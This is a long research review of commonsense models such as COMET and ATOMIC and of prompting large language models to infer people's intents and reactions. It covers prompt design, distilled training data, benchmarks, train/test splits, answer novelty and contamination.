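COMET was the leading model of its kind for several years. In *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*, Bhargava and Ng (2022) called it arguably the most successful way to generate commonsense knowledge with a pretrained model. By then, Hwang and colleagues had trained a newer version on their extended ATOMIC, starting from BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder model.

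New models of this kind are hard to find. One late example is Time-aware COMET (2024), which adds knowledge about time and is cited in *An Interdisciplinary Review of Commonsense Reasoning and Intent Detection* (2025). Recent projects more often use the BART version unchanged and build around it.

They are most often used to help chatbots respond with empathy. *Mind2* (2025) describes five earlier emotional-support systems that draw on COMET or ATOMIC. *TOOL-ED* (2024) lets a large language model call COMET as a tool to get the speaker's likely intents, needs and reactions.

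Models trained this way can predict the wrong reactions and intents. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qi, 2026) prints COMET's output for someone who complains that their friends never pay for anything and always look to them when the bill comes. The speaker is annoyed. COMET predicts the reactions "annoyed", "angry", "happy", "sad" and "satisfied", and its predicted intents include "to avoid paying".

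These answers make more sense if COMET treated the friends as PersonX. The friends are the subject of "They never pay for anything", may well want to avoid paying, and could be satisfied with the arrangement. COMET learned from phrases with one clear agent, but in a conversation the agent isn't marked. When it received a separate description of the situation, in which the speaker says "I am so sick of being used by my friends", all five reactions it gave were negative.

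*Cause-Aware Empathetic Response Generation via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports similar conflicts between COMET's inferences and the conversation. Its solution is to give COMET only the phrase that states the cause of the emotion, such as "I just broke up with my girlfriend". This is sensible because such a phrase closely resembles the events COMET was trained on.

Qi gives COMET both the conversation and the situation description, and trains the rest of the system to weigh the results. The system identified the speaker's emotion from 32 options 46.1% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the older COMET-based system it builds on. Much of the gain may come from the situation description, since accuracy fell to 36.6% without the module that combines the two sources. The system also learned to give COMET's predicted reactions very little weight when writing replies, which is discouraging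 because COMET is meant to supply those reactions.

COMET can also help detect misinformation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Misinformation Detection by Visiting Potential Commonsense Conflict*, extract claims from an article and compare them with COMET's answers. If an article says that meat floss (dried, shredded meat) is made of cotton, COMET's answer will differ, and the system adds a sentence pointing out the conflict before a detector classifies the article. This improved existing detectors on five datasets. The method treats COMET's answers as true, which is more reasonable for what food is made of than for people's motives, because someone in a true story may have an unusual reason for what they did.

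*Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies on emotional support more broadly, published between 2020 and May 2024. It describes a shift from specialized models, often with added sources of knowledge, to general-purpose language models, which are more flexible but raise concerns about reliability and safety. COMET is probably still used partly because it is convenient. Running it on a whole dataset takes little computing power, its output always covers the same set of questions, and researchers who extend an older system can keep its COMET component to make the comparison fair.

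Researchers have also used ATOMIC for purposes other than training models to infer intents and reactions. *MMCOMET* (2026), despite its name, is a collection that links nearly a million statements from the extended ATOMIC to images. *Hey, guess what* (2026) uses events from ATOMIC to study what people and language models infer about typicality.

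## Prompting a general-purpose language model

A general-purpose language model can infer intents and reactions through few-shot prompting, without being trained for the task. When researchers first compared this method with COMET in 2020, COMET's answers were clearly better. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, but small models trained for the task still have some advantages.

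### Writing the prompt

COMET learned what "xIntent" means from many thousands of annotated examples. A prompted model has only the prompt to go by. A prompt for intents might look like this:

> Give the person's most likely reason in two to six words. Write "none" if the person did not do it on purpose.
>
> 1. Sam sets an alarm for 4 a.m. Reason for doing it: to catch an early flight
>
> 2. Jordan trips on the stairs. Reason for doing it: none
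>
> 3. Robin reads Casey's diary. Reason for doing it: to find out a secret
>
> 4. Alex drinks coffee in the morning. Reason for doing it:

The model should continue with a short phrase such as "to wake up", "to have energy" or "to enjoy the taste". Some answers would be sensible remarks about Alex but wrong for this relation:

| Answer | Problem |
|---|---|
| to drink coffee | repeats the event |
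| to wash the cup | what Alex wants to do next (xWant) |
| alert | how Alex feels afterwards (xReact) |
| Alex slept badly and has a long day ahead | background in a full sentence, not an intent |

Relations are easy to word badly. *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* (Da, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) expressed xIntent as "Because of [event], PersonX wanted", which sounds like a question about what the event made PersonX want. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) used "intends to", as in an example where Devin gets the newspaper and intends to read it. Reading the newspaper is both Devin's reason for getting it and what Devin will do next.

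West and colleagues recommend numbering the examples and phrasing them so that the wording implies the relation. They also got better answers by replacing PersonX and PersonY with ordinary names, then put the variables back afterwards. However, all seven examples in their intent prompt have a motive. A model that sees only such examples will probably invent a motive for tripping on the stairs, so it's worth including an unintended event.

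The same layout works for reactions if each line ends with "As a result, Alex feels:" or "As a result, other people feel:". The prompt about other people's reactions also needs an example in which nobody else is affected.

### Sampling several answers

Running the prompt once gives one answer. To estimate how likely different motives are, the user can run it many times and count the answers that mean the same thing. The counts depend on a setting called temperature. If the model gives a possible next word $w$ the probability $p(w)$, then at temperature $T$ it draws that word with probability

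$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the most probable words. Suppose the next word determines whether the motive is being alert, enjoying the taste or warming up, with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. At a temperature of 0.4, these become 87%, 10% and 3%. A low temperature is fine for getting one safe answer, but it makes the less common motives look much rarer than the model estimates.

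The user then removes answers that are duplicates, copy the event, or are in the wrong format. A second model, called a critic, can check whether the remaining answers make sense.

### GPT-3 against COMET

Hwang and colleagues ran the first large comparison on their extended version of ATOMIC. They gave GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, five randomly chosen examples of each relation. They compared it mainly with a BART-based COMET model, which has about 400 million parameters and which they had fine-tuned on roughly 1.08 million statements. Both models answered questions about events that were not in the training examples. People accepted 73.0% of GPT-3's answers and 84.5% of COMET's.

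A COMET model based on GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 72.5% after training on a million statements. GPT-3 scored about the same when given five examples per relation.

Da and colleagues tested how many of those statements a model needs. They fine-tuned T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, on three examples for each of the 23 relations, or 69 in total. People accepted 75.7% of its answers, compared with 71.7% for GPT-3 with three examples in its prompt and 86.4% for T5 trained on the full collection.

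Da and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to express knowledge it already has from pretraining. Most of the parameter change was in the attention layers of the part that writes the answer, while the feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests that models store knowledge, changed little. This evidence is suggestive, but they trained on at most 300 examples per relation, too few to teach the model much about the world anyway. Training on the full collection still added almost 11 points.

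T5 did much better when the input expressed the relation in English than when it used a new token, as the original COMET did. With 30 examples per relation, its BLEU-1 score (the share of matching single words) was 31.9 with English and 18.1 with new tokens. Even 300 examples with new tokens gave only 25.2. When the researchers shuffled the English wordings, so that the phrase for one relation stood for another, the score fell to 15.6. BLEU is a poor guide to quality, but these differences are large, and the drop after shuffling shows that the benefit came from the meaning of the words. Rephrasing the prompts without changing their meaning lowered the score by only about a point.

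GPT-3 sometimes gave the wrong kind of answer. When asked how people would describe someone who wants to learn to swim, it answered "a good idea". It also tended to copy the event or write unnecessary full sentences. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text and lacked the later training that makes current models follow instructions, so its 2020 scores partly measure how well it picked up a format from a few examples.

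### Having GPT-3 write the training data

West and colleagues combined the two approaches. They had GPT-3 write a new collection of statements, filtered it and trained a small model on the result. Their procedure had four steps:

1. The largest version of GPT-3 wrote 165,000 new events. Each prompt contained ten events drawn at random from 100 good ones in the extended ATOMIC.
2. Curie, a smaller and cheaper version, wrote ten answers per event for each of seven relations, including xIntent and xReact but not oReact. After the researchers removed duplicates and fragments, about 6.5 million of some 11.5 million statements remained.
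3. People judged 10,000 of these statements, one person per statement. The researchers used these judgments to train and test a critic based on RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the statements the critic accepted.

In symbols, filtering changes the distribution over statements $x$ from GPT-3's own, $P_L(x)$, to

$$P(x) \propto P_L(x) \cdot A(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is 1 if the critic accepts the statement and 0 otherwise. Accepted statements keep their relative frequencies. The critic can be more or less strict:

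| Collection | Statements | Accepted by people | Accepted answers from GPT-2 XL trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people (extended ATOMIC, same seven relations) | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| Written by GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| Moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| Strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

With either filter, GPT-3's statements were better than those written by people, and a model trained on them was better than one trained on the human-written statements. West and colleagues estimate that the unfiltered GPT-3 collection cost about $6,000, compared with $40,000 for the human-written one.

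The critic rejected answers that contradicted the event, such as someone who can't find his shirt and is therefore wearing it, and events that made little sense, such as having a fire in the bath. About half of its advantage over random filtering came from judging the event and the answer separately.

Strict filtering also discards many good statements. Judging by the acceptance rates, people would have accepted about two thirds of the statements it removed. West and colleagues worried that only safe answers would survive, but the share of statements with distinct wording rose from 68% to 80%. Because that measure only counts differences in wording, the critic may still have removed unusual motives.

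On the same test, people accepted only 73.3% of GPT-3's answers, so even the model trained on unfiltered statements did better than its teacher. This may be partly because these answers came from Curie rather than the largest GPT-3 model, and because the researchers sampled them at random, which also lowered COMET's precision.

GPT-3 repeated its answers more often than people did, especially for reactions. Its roughly one million xReact statements contain about 2,000 different reactions, while 62,000 statements written by people contain 12,000. The human count may be too high, since the paper reports an average length of four words for those reactions, compared with 1.5 in Event2Mind. GPT-3's intents were more varied than its reactions, with 135,000 different answers in 966,000 statements, but people wrote 30,000 different intents in only 55,000 statements.

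These are the main results of the three studies side by side:

| Study | Model | Examples of the task | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | GPT-3, prompted | 5 per relation | 73.0% |
| Hwang and colleagues | COMET (BART) | 1.08 million | 84.5% |
| Da and colleagues | GPT-3, prompted | 3 per relation | 71.7% |
| Da and colleagues | COMET (T5) | 3 per relation | 75.7% |
| Da and colleagues | COMET (T5) | full collection | 86.4% |
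| West and colleagues | GPT-3, prompted | up to 10 per relation | 73.3% |
| West and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, trained on GPT-3's statements | 2.5 million, strictly filtered | 87.5% |

These scores can be reliably compared only within a study. COMET based on GPT-2 XL scored 72.5% in the test by Hwang and colleagues and 81.5% in the one by West and colleagues, which used fewer relations and different raters. All of these figures are averages over several relations, so they don't show how well each model inferred intents and reactions.

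### Newer models and motives

Current models are far stronger than GPT-3 and very likely beat the 2020 version of COMET on simple event phrases, but human ratings of their answers to ATOMIC-style questions are hard to find. The closest study, by Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues, had no human raters. Researchers now mostly test models with multiple-choice questions about longer situations.

The most relevant of these tests is *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025). It has 200 situations, each with a description of a person and three questions. One question gives the person's behaviour and asks for the motive, one gives the motive and asks for the behaviour, and one asks for both. For example, someone might choose a phone with a long battery life because they want to feel safe when travelling. The situations are based on Amazon reviews, blog posts and invented personas. Language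 models drafted the questions, and the researchers revised each one by hand.

GPT-4o, the best of 29 models, answered 80.9% of the questions correctly. People agreed with the prepared answers 93% of the time, and the researchers then corrected the questions that caused disagreement. GPT-4o did much better on the Amazon situations (92.2%) than on the personas (76.9%) or blogs (77.4%). Motives involving love and belonging were especially difficult across the models.

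Yong and colleagues used strong models to sort the questions by difficulty and deliberately kept a share of hard ones, and only a third of the questions ask for a motive alone. The gap between GPT-4o and people therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o would misjudge a fifth of everyday motives. All the models also date from 2024 or earlier.

*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on 800 questions designed to defeat shortcuts. The questions cover beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal language, and the answers often depend on who has seen what. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored below 61%, compared with 87% for human experts, although both models had scored 87% to 88% on an easier test. The questions are closer to false-belief tests than to "PersonX drinks coffee", so they are a poor measure of how well models infer typical motives. The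 results suggest that a model can be good at typical cases and still struggle when the motive depends on what someone knows.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it answers usually helps with mathematics. On MotiveBench, it made most models worse:

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.3% | 73.5% |
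| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.6% | 54.5% |

After reading individual cases, Yong and colleagues suggest that the models used reasoning to pick the most logical motive, while people had chosen the one that best fitted the situation. The models also overthought, giving too much weight to unlikely options. This explanation is plausible because the right answer in this task is what most people would say. In the coffee example, a model could reject "to wake up" because caffeine takes a while to work.

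Many models from 2025 and 2026 are trained to reason before answering, so the MotiveBench result may not apply to them. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares such models with similar ones that answer directly (for example, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3) on three tests of inferring mental states. The reasoning models generally did no better, and their errors were concentrated in their longer responses. Limiting the length of the reasoning improved the results, so the length itself seems to cause some of the errors, although hard questions probably also lead to both longer responses and more errors.

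The same study found that step-by-step prompting helped models that normally answer directly, contrary to MotiveBench's findings. Unlike tracking what several people believe, recognising an ordinary motive may not take several steps. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is also more favourable towards reasoning. For short event phrases, it makes sense to start with direct answers and add reasoning only if it improves results on a sample that people have judged.

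### Prompt a large model or train a small one?

For a few hundred or a few thousand events, prompting a current large model is the better choice. It needs no training data, and the prompt can include context that COMET was never trained to handle, such as the earlier lines of a story or a description of the person. Prompting also allows narrower questions, such as how PersonY and PersonY's mother each feel, whereas COMET treats all the others as one group.

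Training a small model makes more sense than prompting when the same questions have to be answered millions of times, or when the data can't leave the user's own computers. For a single dataset, prompting can be inexpensive. West and colleagues estimated in 2021 that it cost a tenth of a cent per statement. At that price, ten answers to each of three questions about every Event2Mind event would cost about $740, a tenth of what the human annotation cost. Prices have changed since then, and models that reason at length cost more per answer.

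Small models can also compete on quality if their training is recent. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 700 of their difficult questions, rewarding it for correct answers and for orderly, well-supported reasoning of moderate length. It beat Llama 3.1 70B on all eight of their tests, including MotiveBench and Social IQa. In *HumanLLM*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on about 1.2 million examples based on posts and reviews by real users, and also report substantial gains on MotiveBench. Their method resembles that of West and colleagues, since one large model wrote the questions and answers and another filtered them. However, MotiveBench also draws on blog posts and Amazon reviews, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of text.

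A model trained for this task formats its answers more consistently than a prompted general-purpose model. COMET gives short phrases because every example it learned from was a short phrase. In a study by Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were prompted for concise dialogue turns but wrote turns that were on average 35% longer than the originals. Current models follow such instructions better, and a program can reject answers that are too long.

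It is harder to get varied answers from a prompted model than from a fine-tuned one. Sampling at a temperature of 1 helps, and so does asking for several different motives in one response, but the resulting list doesn't show how common each motive is. A model fine-tuned on many people's answers can learn this from how often each motive appears in them.

The two approaches also differ in who decides what counts as an answer. In a trained model, this depends on the instructions given to annotators and on their habits, and changing it means collecting new data. With a prompt, the user can redefine an intent in one sentence, for example to count reluctantly paying a fine as deliberate. But small changes in wording or an update to the model can also shift the answers unintentionally. Anyone comparing results over time should therefore keep the prompt, examples, temperature and model version fixed.

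## Testing on unseen events

The reason for training a model on annotated events is to get answers for events that nobody has annotated, so researchers test it on unseen ones. But "unseen" can mean several things. Suppose the training data include "PersonX drinks coffee in the morning" with the intent "to wake up". A test might then contain any of the following:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
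| The wording | PersonX has a cup of coffee after getting up |
| The event | PersonX takes a cold shower |
| The answer | PersonX drinks pickle juice "to stop a cramp", an intent that no annotator gave in training |
| The situation | PersonX drinks coffee in the morning although a doctor has forbidden it |
| The text | An event that appears nowhere in the model's pretraining data |

An event usually counts as unseen if its exact phrase is absent from the training examples. This guarantees a new wording and nothing more.

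### How researchers split the events

Rashkin and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of Event2Mind's phrases to the training set. No training phrase is also in the development or test set, but near-duplicates can be. For example, "PersonX eats pasta for dinner" could be in the test set and "PersonX eats ___ for dinner" in the training set, although people would give much the same intents for both.

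If a test event has $k$ near-duplicates elsewhere in the corpus, each of them has about an 80% chance of landing in the training set. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.2^k,$$

which is 80% for one near-duplicate, 96% for two and 99.2% for three. A model tested on an event with three near-duplicates has almost certainly learned from a very similar one.

Rashkin and colleagues didn't count near-duplicates, so it's unclear how many test events have them. The corpus has only one distinct verb for every 19 events, which suggests that most test events share at least a verb with several training events.

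Sap and colleagues used a stricter rule for ATOMIC, always putting events that share their first two content words in the same set. "PersonX drinks coffee in the morning" and "PersonX drinks coffee at work" share "drinks" and "coffee", so a model can't train on one and be tested on the other.

However, the rule splits events by their words, not their meaning. "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee" and "PersonX sips coffee" can end up on opposite sides of the split because the first starts with "drinks" and "cup" and the second with "sips" and "coffee". *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example from ATOMIC, which has "PersonX applies for a credit card" in its training set and "PersonX applies for a loan" in its development set. The loan event is new, but a model that has learned why people apply for credit cards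 needs little else to infer why they apply for loans.

A harder test would hold out a whole topic, such as every event about money. Neither Event2Mind nor ATOMIC does this. Their splits also differ in strictness, so scores on the two aren't comparable, even if the measure is the same.

### Copying the most similar event

One way to find out how much a split gives away is to test a system that only copies. A nearest-neighbour baseline takes a test event $e$, finds the training event most similar to it,

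$$e^* = \arg\max_{e' \in \text{training}} \text{sim}(e, e'),$$

and returns the answers people gave for $e^*$. Similarity usually means closeness between the two events' vectors. For "PersonX drinks a cup of tea", such a system might find the coffee event and return "to wake up" and "alert". It never produces an answer of its own.

Sap and colleagues compared a baseline of this kind with their four neural models. These are the BLEU-2 scores on the test set for intents and reactions, along with the only other relation on which the baseline won:

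| Relation | Nearest neighbour | Best neural model |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | 6.64 | 8.68 |
| xReact | 4.59 | 5.43 |
| oReact | 5.88 | 5.08 |
| oEffect (what happens to others) | 7.58 | 7.16 |

Copying beat all four neural models on others' reactions, on the development set too. It lost on the other five relations, including by almost 7 points on what PersonX needed to do beforehand.

These scores don't establish that the neural models were worse than the copying baseline at inferring how other people feel. BLEU is unreliable for one-word answers, and human judges did not rate the copied ones. The neural models' scores were also averaged over ten answers per event, whereas the baseline may have returned only the few reactions that annotators had written, which would have given it fewer chances to be wrong. Still, the scores don't support the claim that the 2019 models had learned something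 general about others' reactions.

COMET did better, with an average BLEU-2 of 15.1 across all nine relations, compared with 6.6 for the nearest-neighbour baseline. Bosselut and colleagues give no separate figure for others' reactions, so it isn't known whether COMET also beat the baseline there.

### Moving between two events

Rashkin and colleagues used events from outside the training set when they decoded answers along the line between two event vectors. The answers changed gradually, which is a nice demonstration but proves very little, because a small change in the vector produces a small change in the probabilities in any network of this type, including one that has merely memorised its training data. The result also can't be scored, since there is no right answer halfway between washing something and cutting it. The only informative part is that changing the verb led to different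 answers at the two ends, and an ordinary test on many such pairs would measure that better.

### How new are COMET's answers?

Bosselut and colleagues counted how much of COMET's output was absent from its training data. A complete statement consists of an event, a relation and an answer. All of COMET's statements about test events were necessarily new, because none of those events were in the training set. Even a random answer would have made a new statement.

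The answers are a better measure, and only 9.7% of them were new. The other 90.3% were phrases annotators had already written about other events. ATOMIC's earlier models had similar shares, between 7.4% and 9.5%. Pretraining made surprisingly little difference, since COMET without it still produced 7.3% new answers.

If each different answer is counted only once, however, 51.2% of COMET's answers were new. The two figures differ because COMET repeated familiar answers often and most new ones rarely. We can calculate from them that it used each familiar answer at least nine times on average.

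Bosselut and colleagues also list some new statements, drawn at random from the development set, including six about reactions. COMET predicts "happy" for someone who moves house, and for other people's reactions to a birth and to an outing with friends. Its other answers are "satisfied" after a meal of pancakes, "proud" after making something at work, and "grateful" when somebody's friend receives something. The researchers judged all six statements plausible, and all six count as new, but none contains a new answer.

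### Less training data

COMET could have managed without most of its training data:

| Share of training data | Perplexity | BLEU-2 | New answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.8 | 5.1 | 7.2% |
| 10% | 13.7 | 12.7 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 11.8 | 14.0 | 9.3% |
| 100% | 11.1 | 14.3 | 9.5% |
| 100%, without pretraining | 15.2 | 13.2 | 7.1% |

Increasing the training data from 1% to 10% of the full set raised BLEU by 7.6 points, while the remaining 90% added only 1.6. A pretrained model with a tenth of the data also did about as well as a network trained from scratch on all of it, so pretraining helped roughly as much as annotating ten times as much data. The scores with all the data differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

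Training COMET on less data may not show whether it depends on training on similar events, because a smaller sample may still include most of the events. ATOMIC has about 36 training statements per event. If the researchers drew single statements at random, a 10% sample would still cover about 98% of the events, with fewer statements about each. A 1% sample would cover about 31%. Removing whole events would be a cleaner test of whether a model needs similar ones.

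### Taking answers out of the training data

COMET's novelty figures don't show whether it reused answers from its training data because they were right or because it had trouble producing others. Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?* by controlling which answers a model saw in training.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 XL and three collections of commonsense statements: ATOMIC, ConceptNet, and TupleKB, which contains scientific facts such as that salt dissolves in water. Every test question was about a subject (in ATOMIC, an event phrase) that didn't occur in the training questions. They had to re-split ConceptNet because many subjects in its original test set were also in its training set.

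They then divided the training statements into those whose answers also occur in the test set and those whose answers don't. The model always trained on all of the second group, along with 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the first. For example, if "to wake up" is the answer to a test question, then at 0% no fine-tuning statement has that answer, though the model learned the phrase in pretraining. The researchers also divided the test questions by whether their answers occur anywhere in the full training set.

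When trained on all the data, the model did much better on test questions with familiar answers than on those with unfamiliar ones. As the researchers removed familiar answers from the training data, scores on the questions with those answers dropped, while scores on the other questions stayed about the same. This happened with every training method they tried.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar answers is weak evidence by itself. An answer that never appears in hundreds of thousands of training statements is probably long or oddly specific, so it would be harder for any system to predict. The drop in scores after removing statements from the training data is more convincing because the questions stay the same and only the training changes. Removing statements also gives the model less to learn from, but that should have lowered the scores on unfamiliar answers too.

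Even so, the experiment probably makes the model look more limited than it is. Fine-tuning on thousands of reactions that never include "happy" trains a model not to give that answer, so its scores fall even if it can infer that the person is happy. The researchers also scored answers with METEOR, which gives only limited credit for different wording. The results do show that a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL mostly learned to connect new events with answers it had already seen, and Wang and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

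They also tried giving the model the most similar training statement as an example before each question, which in effect gave it the nearest neighbour's answer. This helped a good deal on TupleKB, raising METEOR from 0.215 to 0.262. On ATOMIC it did not help the fine-tuned model, which scored 0.291 without the example and 0.289 with it. Either the model had already learned what it could from similar events, or the nearest event was often too different to help.

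Training on one kind of knowledge didn't help with another. Models first trained on two of the collections did no better on the third than models that started fresh, even if they then received only 1% of its training data. Learning physical facts, such as that salt dissolves in water, apparently doesn't help much with inferring people's motives, such as why PersonX reads PersonY's diary.

### Is it wrong to reuse answers?

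Reusing words from the training data is mostly fine for reactions, because people describe feelings with a small set of common words. If a model predicts "happy" for "PersonX moves house", an event that was not in its training data, it has still made an inference, because it selected "happy" over words like "ashamed" or "bored".

Intents are different because they often have to mention something specific to the event. If PersonX buys a kayak, "to have fun" is acceptable, but "to go kayaking" is better. A model that sticks to familiar answers will tend to give the vague one, and human judges will usually accept it, so precision doesn't reveal the problem.

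ATOMIC's published counts allow a rough comparison between COMET and people. The collection has about 309,500 different answers, of which 47,400 occur more than once. The other 262,000 account for about 30% of its 877,000 statements. An answer that occurs only once can't be in both the training and test sets, so about 30% or more of people's answers to the test events must have been new, compared with 9.7% of COMET's.

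This threefold gap is large enough to suggest that COMET gave generic answers where people gave specific ones, though not all of it reflects a defect in COMET. Some human answers are new only because of a spelling mistake or an extra "the", and beam search favours common phrases. The counts also cover all nine relations, most of which call for longer answers than reactions do.

A model might also give the same popular answers whatever the event is. The simplest check is to compare it with a system that ignores the event and always returns the most common answers for that relation. If human judges accept "happy" and "to have fun" for most events, that system will score fairly well, and only the model's margin over that score comes from using the event. Another check is to shuffle the model's answers among the events and have people judge them again.

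### From one event to a category

People can often handle a new event because they recognise what kind of event it is. Someone who has never heard of chickenpox can infer a lot from being told that it's a contagious disease. He and colleagues set out to give models this ability, which they call conceptualization. Their method has four steps, shown here with the credit card event:

1. Find a part of the event that belongs to a broader category. A credit card is a financial service.
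2. Replace it with the category, which gives "PersonX applies for a financial service".
3. Keep only the inferences that hold for the category in general, such as that PersonX needs to gather personal information.
4. Apply them to another member of the category, such as "PersonX applies for a loan".

The third step is the difficult one, because an inference about a specific event may not hold for the broader category. PersonX may call a dentist to get their teeth cleaned, but that isn't a typical reason for calling a health professional, who might be a vet. Five online workers judged each of about 90,000 statements generalised from inferences that people had made about specific events. Where the workers clearly agreed, they judged 81% of the statements valid.

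He and colleagues then tested whether models could tell the valid statements from the invalid ones. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen valid statement higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. A model like COMET, fine-tuned on ATOMIC, scored 0.50, the same as guessing. Models trained on the workers' judgments scored 0.74 to 0.76.

The COMET-like model scored no better than chance, which is striking because it was good at its usual task. But the test was hard for it. Every invalid statement was true of at least one event in the category, so none were absurd. The researchers also used the probability the model gave an answer to measure whether it classed the answer as valid, although COMET is trained only on good answers and never to reject bad ones. The result shows that the model's probabilities can't be used to check a generalisation,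 but the model wouldn't necessarily fail on the loan event itself.

Adding the generalised statements to the training data helped. He et al. trained a mid-sized GPT-2 on the statements about only 688 ATOMIC events and tested it on the whole collection. BLEU-2 rose from 19.6 to 22.4 when they added generalised statements that people had checked, and to 23.5 with further training on the original statements. Generalised statements that their system had generated and checked raised BLEU-2 only to 20.0, or to 21.0 with further training. Some of the gain may come from having more examples. A fairer comparison would have added the same number of ordinary statements about other events.

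These results are for small models from 2022 and earlier. He et al. found that the 2020 version of COMET linked the cause of chickenpox to chickens, a typical mistake for a model that relies on similar words. Current models can correctly explain how people catch chickenpox. It's less certain that they always identify when an inference applies to one event but not to its whole category.

### Unusual situations

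Event phrases describe ordinary life, so most of the correct answers are ordinary even when every event in the test is new. A model could pass such a test by always assuming that things went as they usually do. Unusual situations are a harder test because the typical answer is wrong.

*UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) pairs ordinary situations, most of them from Social IQa, with unlikely outcomes. The task is to explain how the outcome could have come about. In about a third of the pairs, the outcome is the wrong answer that GPT-3 rated least likely for a Social IQa question. In about half, it is a new improbable answer written by GPT-4. The rest use the wrong endings of short stories. In one example, Tracy has bought many good items at the market, including fish and meat, and gets angry. One person explained that much of the food had expired and that the shopkeepers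 had knowingly sold it to her. The dataset has about 21,000 situations and 41,000 explanations written by people.

Other workers judged GPT-4's explanations to be at least as good overall as the paid workers'. In the Social IQa part, they preferred the human explanation in 31% of cases and GPT-4's in 32%, and rated the rest as equal. In the part based on short stories, they preferred GPT-4's explanation more than twice as often as the human one (43% against 19%).

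Raters liked human explanations that GPT-4 had expanded best. For the Social IQa situations, they preferred these to GPT-4's own explanations 43% of the time and preferred GPT-4's own 20% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to human creativity combined with the detail GPT-4 adds. That may be right, but the expanded explanations were also about three times as long, at 78 tokens against 26. When GPT-4 received the same detailed instructions as the workers, the advantage remained for the Social IQa situations but disappeared for the stories (35% against 34%).

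The task is the reverse of predicting a reaction. The model is told that Tracy is angry and only has to find a reason, which is closer to inferring an intent. A more direct test would add the explanation to the description and ask how Tracy feels. If the model still answers "happy" or "satisfied", its answer reflects the shopping but not the expired meat. The collection already has the data for this test, since it pairs each explanation with the outcome it is supposed to produce. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) extends the idea to real images and to reasoning in both directions.

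*Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction, though mostly of consequences rather than feelings. GPT-4o mini wrote chains of five events in which each event causes the next. A direct question gives the first event and asks for the most plausible long-term outcome. An intervention question adds a sudden event that blocks the usual chain, leading to a less common outcome. GPT-4o answered 80.6% of the direct questions correctly but only 32.2% of the intervention questions.

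Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle with uncommon or sudden events. There are several reasons to doubt that the weakness is as large as it looks:

- All 16 models scored between 24% and 34% on the intervention questions, not far from the 25% that guessing would give with four options. The best was Qwen2 7B, a small model that nobody would expect to beat GPT-4o. When strong and weak models do equally badly, the questions may be at fault.
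- The prompt for writing the chains asked for a common and an uncommon chain with the *same* final event. The paper's description of the questions treats the end of one chain as right and the end of the other as wrong. If the two ends were the same or nearly so, the intended answer would be hard to identify.
- People scored 92% on a sample of the main questions, but they had the diagrams of causes and effects from which GPT-4o mini had written them. The models didn't.
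- Small models improved considerably after training on about 8,400 questions made by the same procedure. They may have learned to reason about sudden events, or they may have learned what GPT-4o mini tends to treat as the right answer.

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Today's best models are far stronger, so 32.2% is not an estimate of their scores. Wu and colleagues (2026) found that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did much worse on questions designed to defeat shortcuts than on an easier test, which is newer evidence that good performance on typical cases doesn't guarantee good performance on altered ones.

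### Events the model may have read about

Keeping test events out of the fine-tuning data was a reasonable safeguard for COMET, but it doesn't ensure that the events are new to a general-purpose model that answers from a prompt. Even if that model was never trained on the task, its pretraining text may include the test events and the answers people gave.

The events in Event2Mind and ATOMIC almost certainly appear in the text that language models are pretrained on, because both papers chose most of their phrases for being common in stories, blogs or books.

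It is harmless for a model to have read about everyday events like drinking coffee before the test. People know about them too, and the task is supposed to measure knowledge of everyday life. The problem is exposure to the annotators' answers, which have been online since 2018 and 2019. A model trained on them can reproduce "to stay awake" as PersonX's reason for drinking coffee without inferring anything. Leaked Social IQa questions pose the same problem.

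Familiar text may have raised scores on part of Com². Its harder section uses detective stories and asks who committed the crime, with the key clue serving as the intervention. GPT-4o answered 56.1% of these questions correctly, compared with 32.2% of the intervention questions that were meant to be easier. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the stories during pretraining, but this is a guess because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

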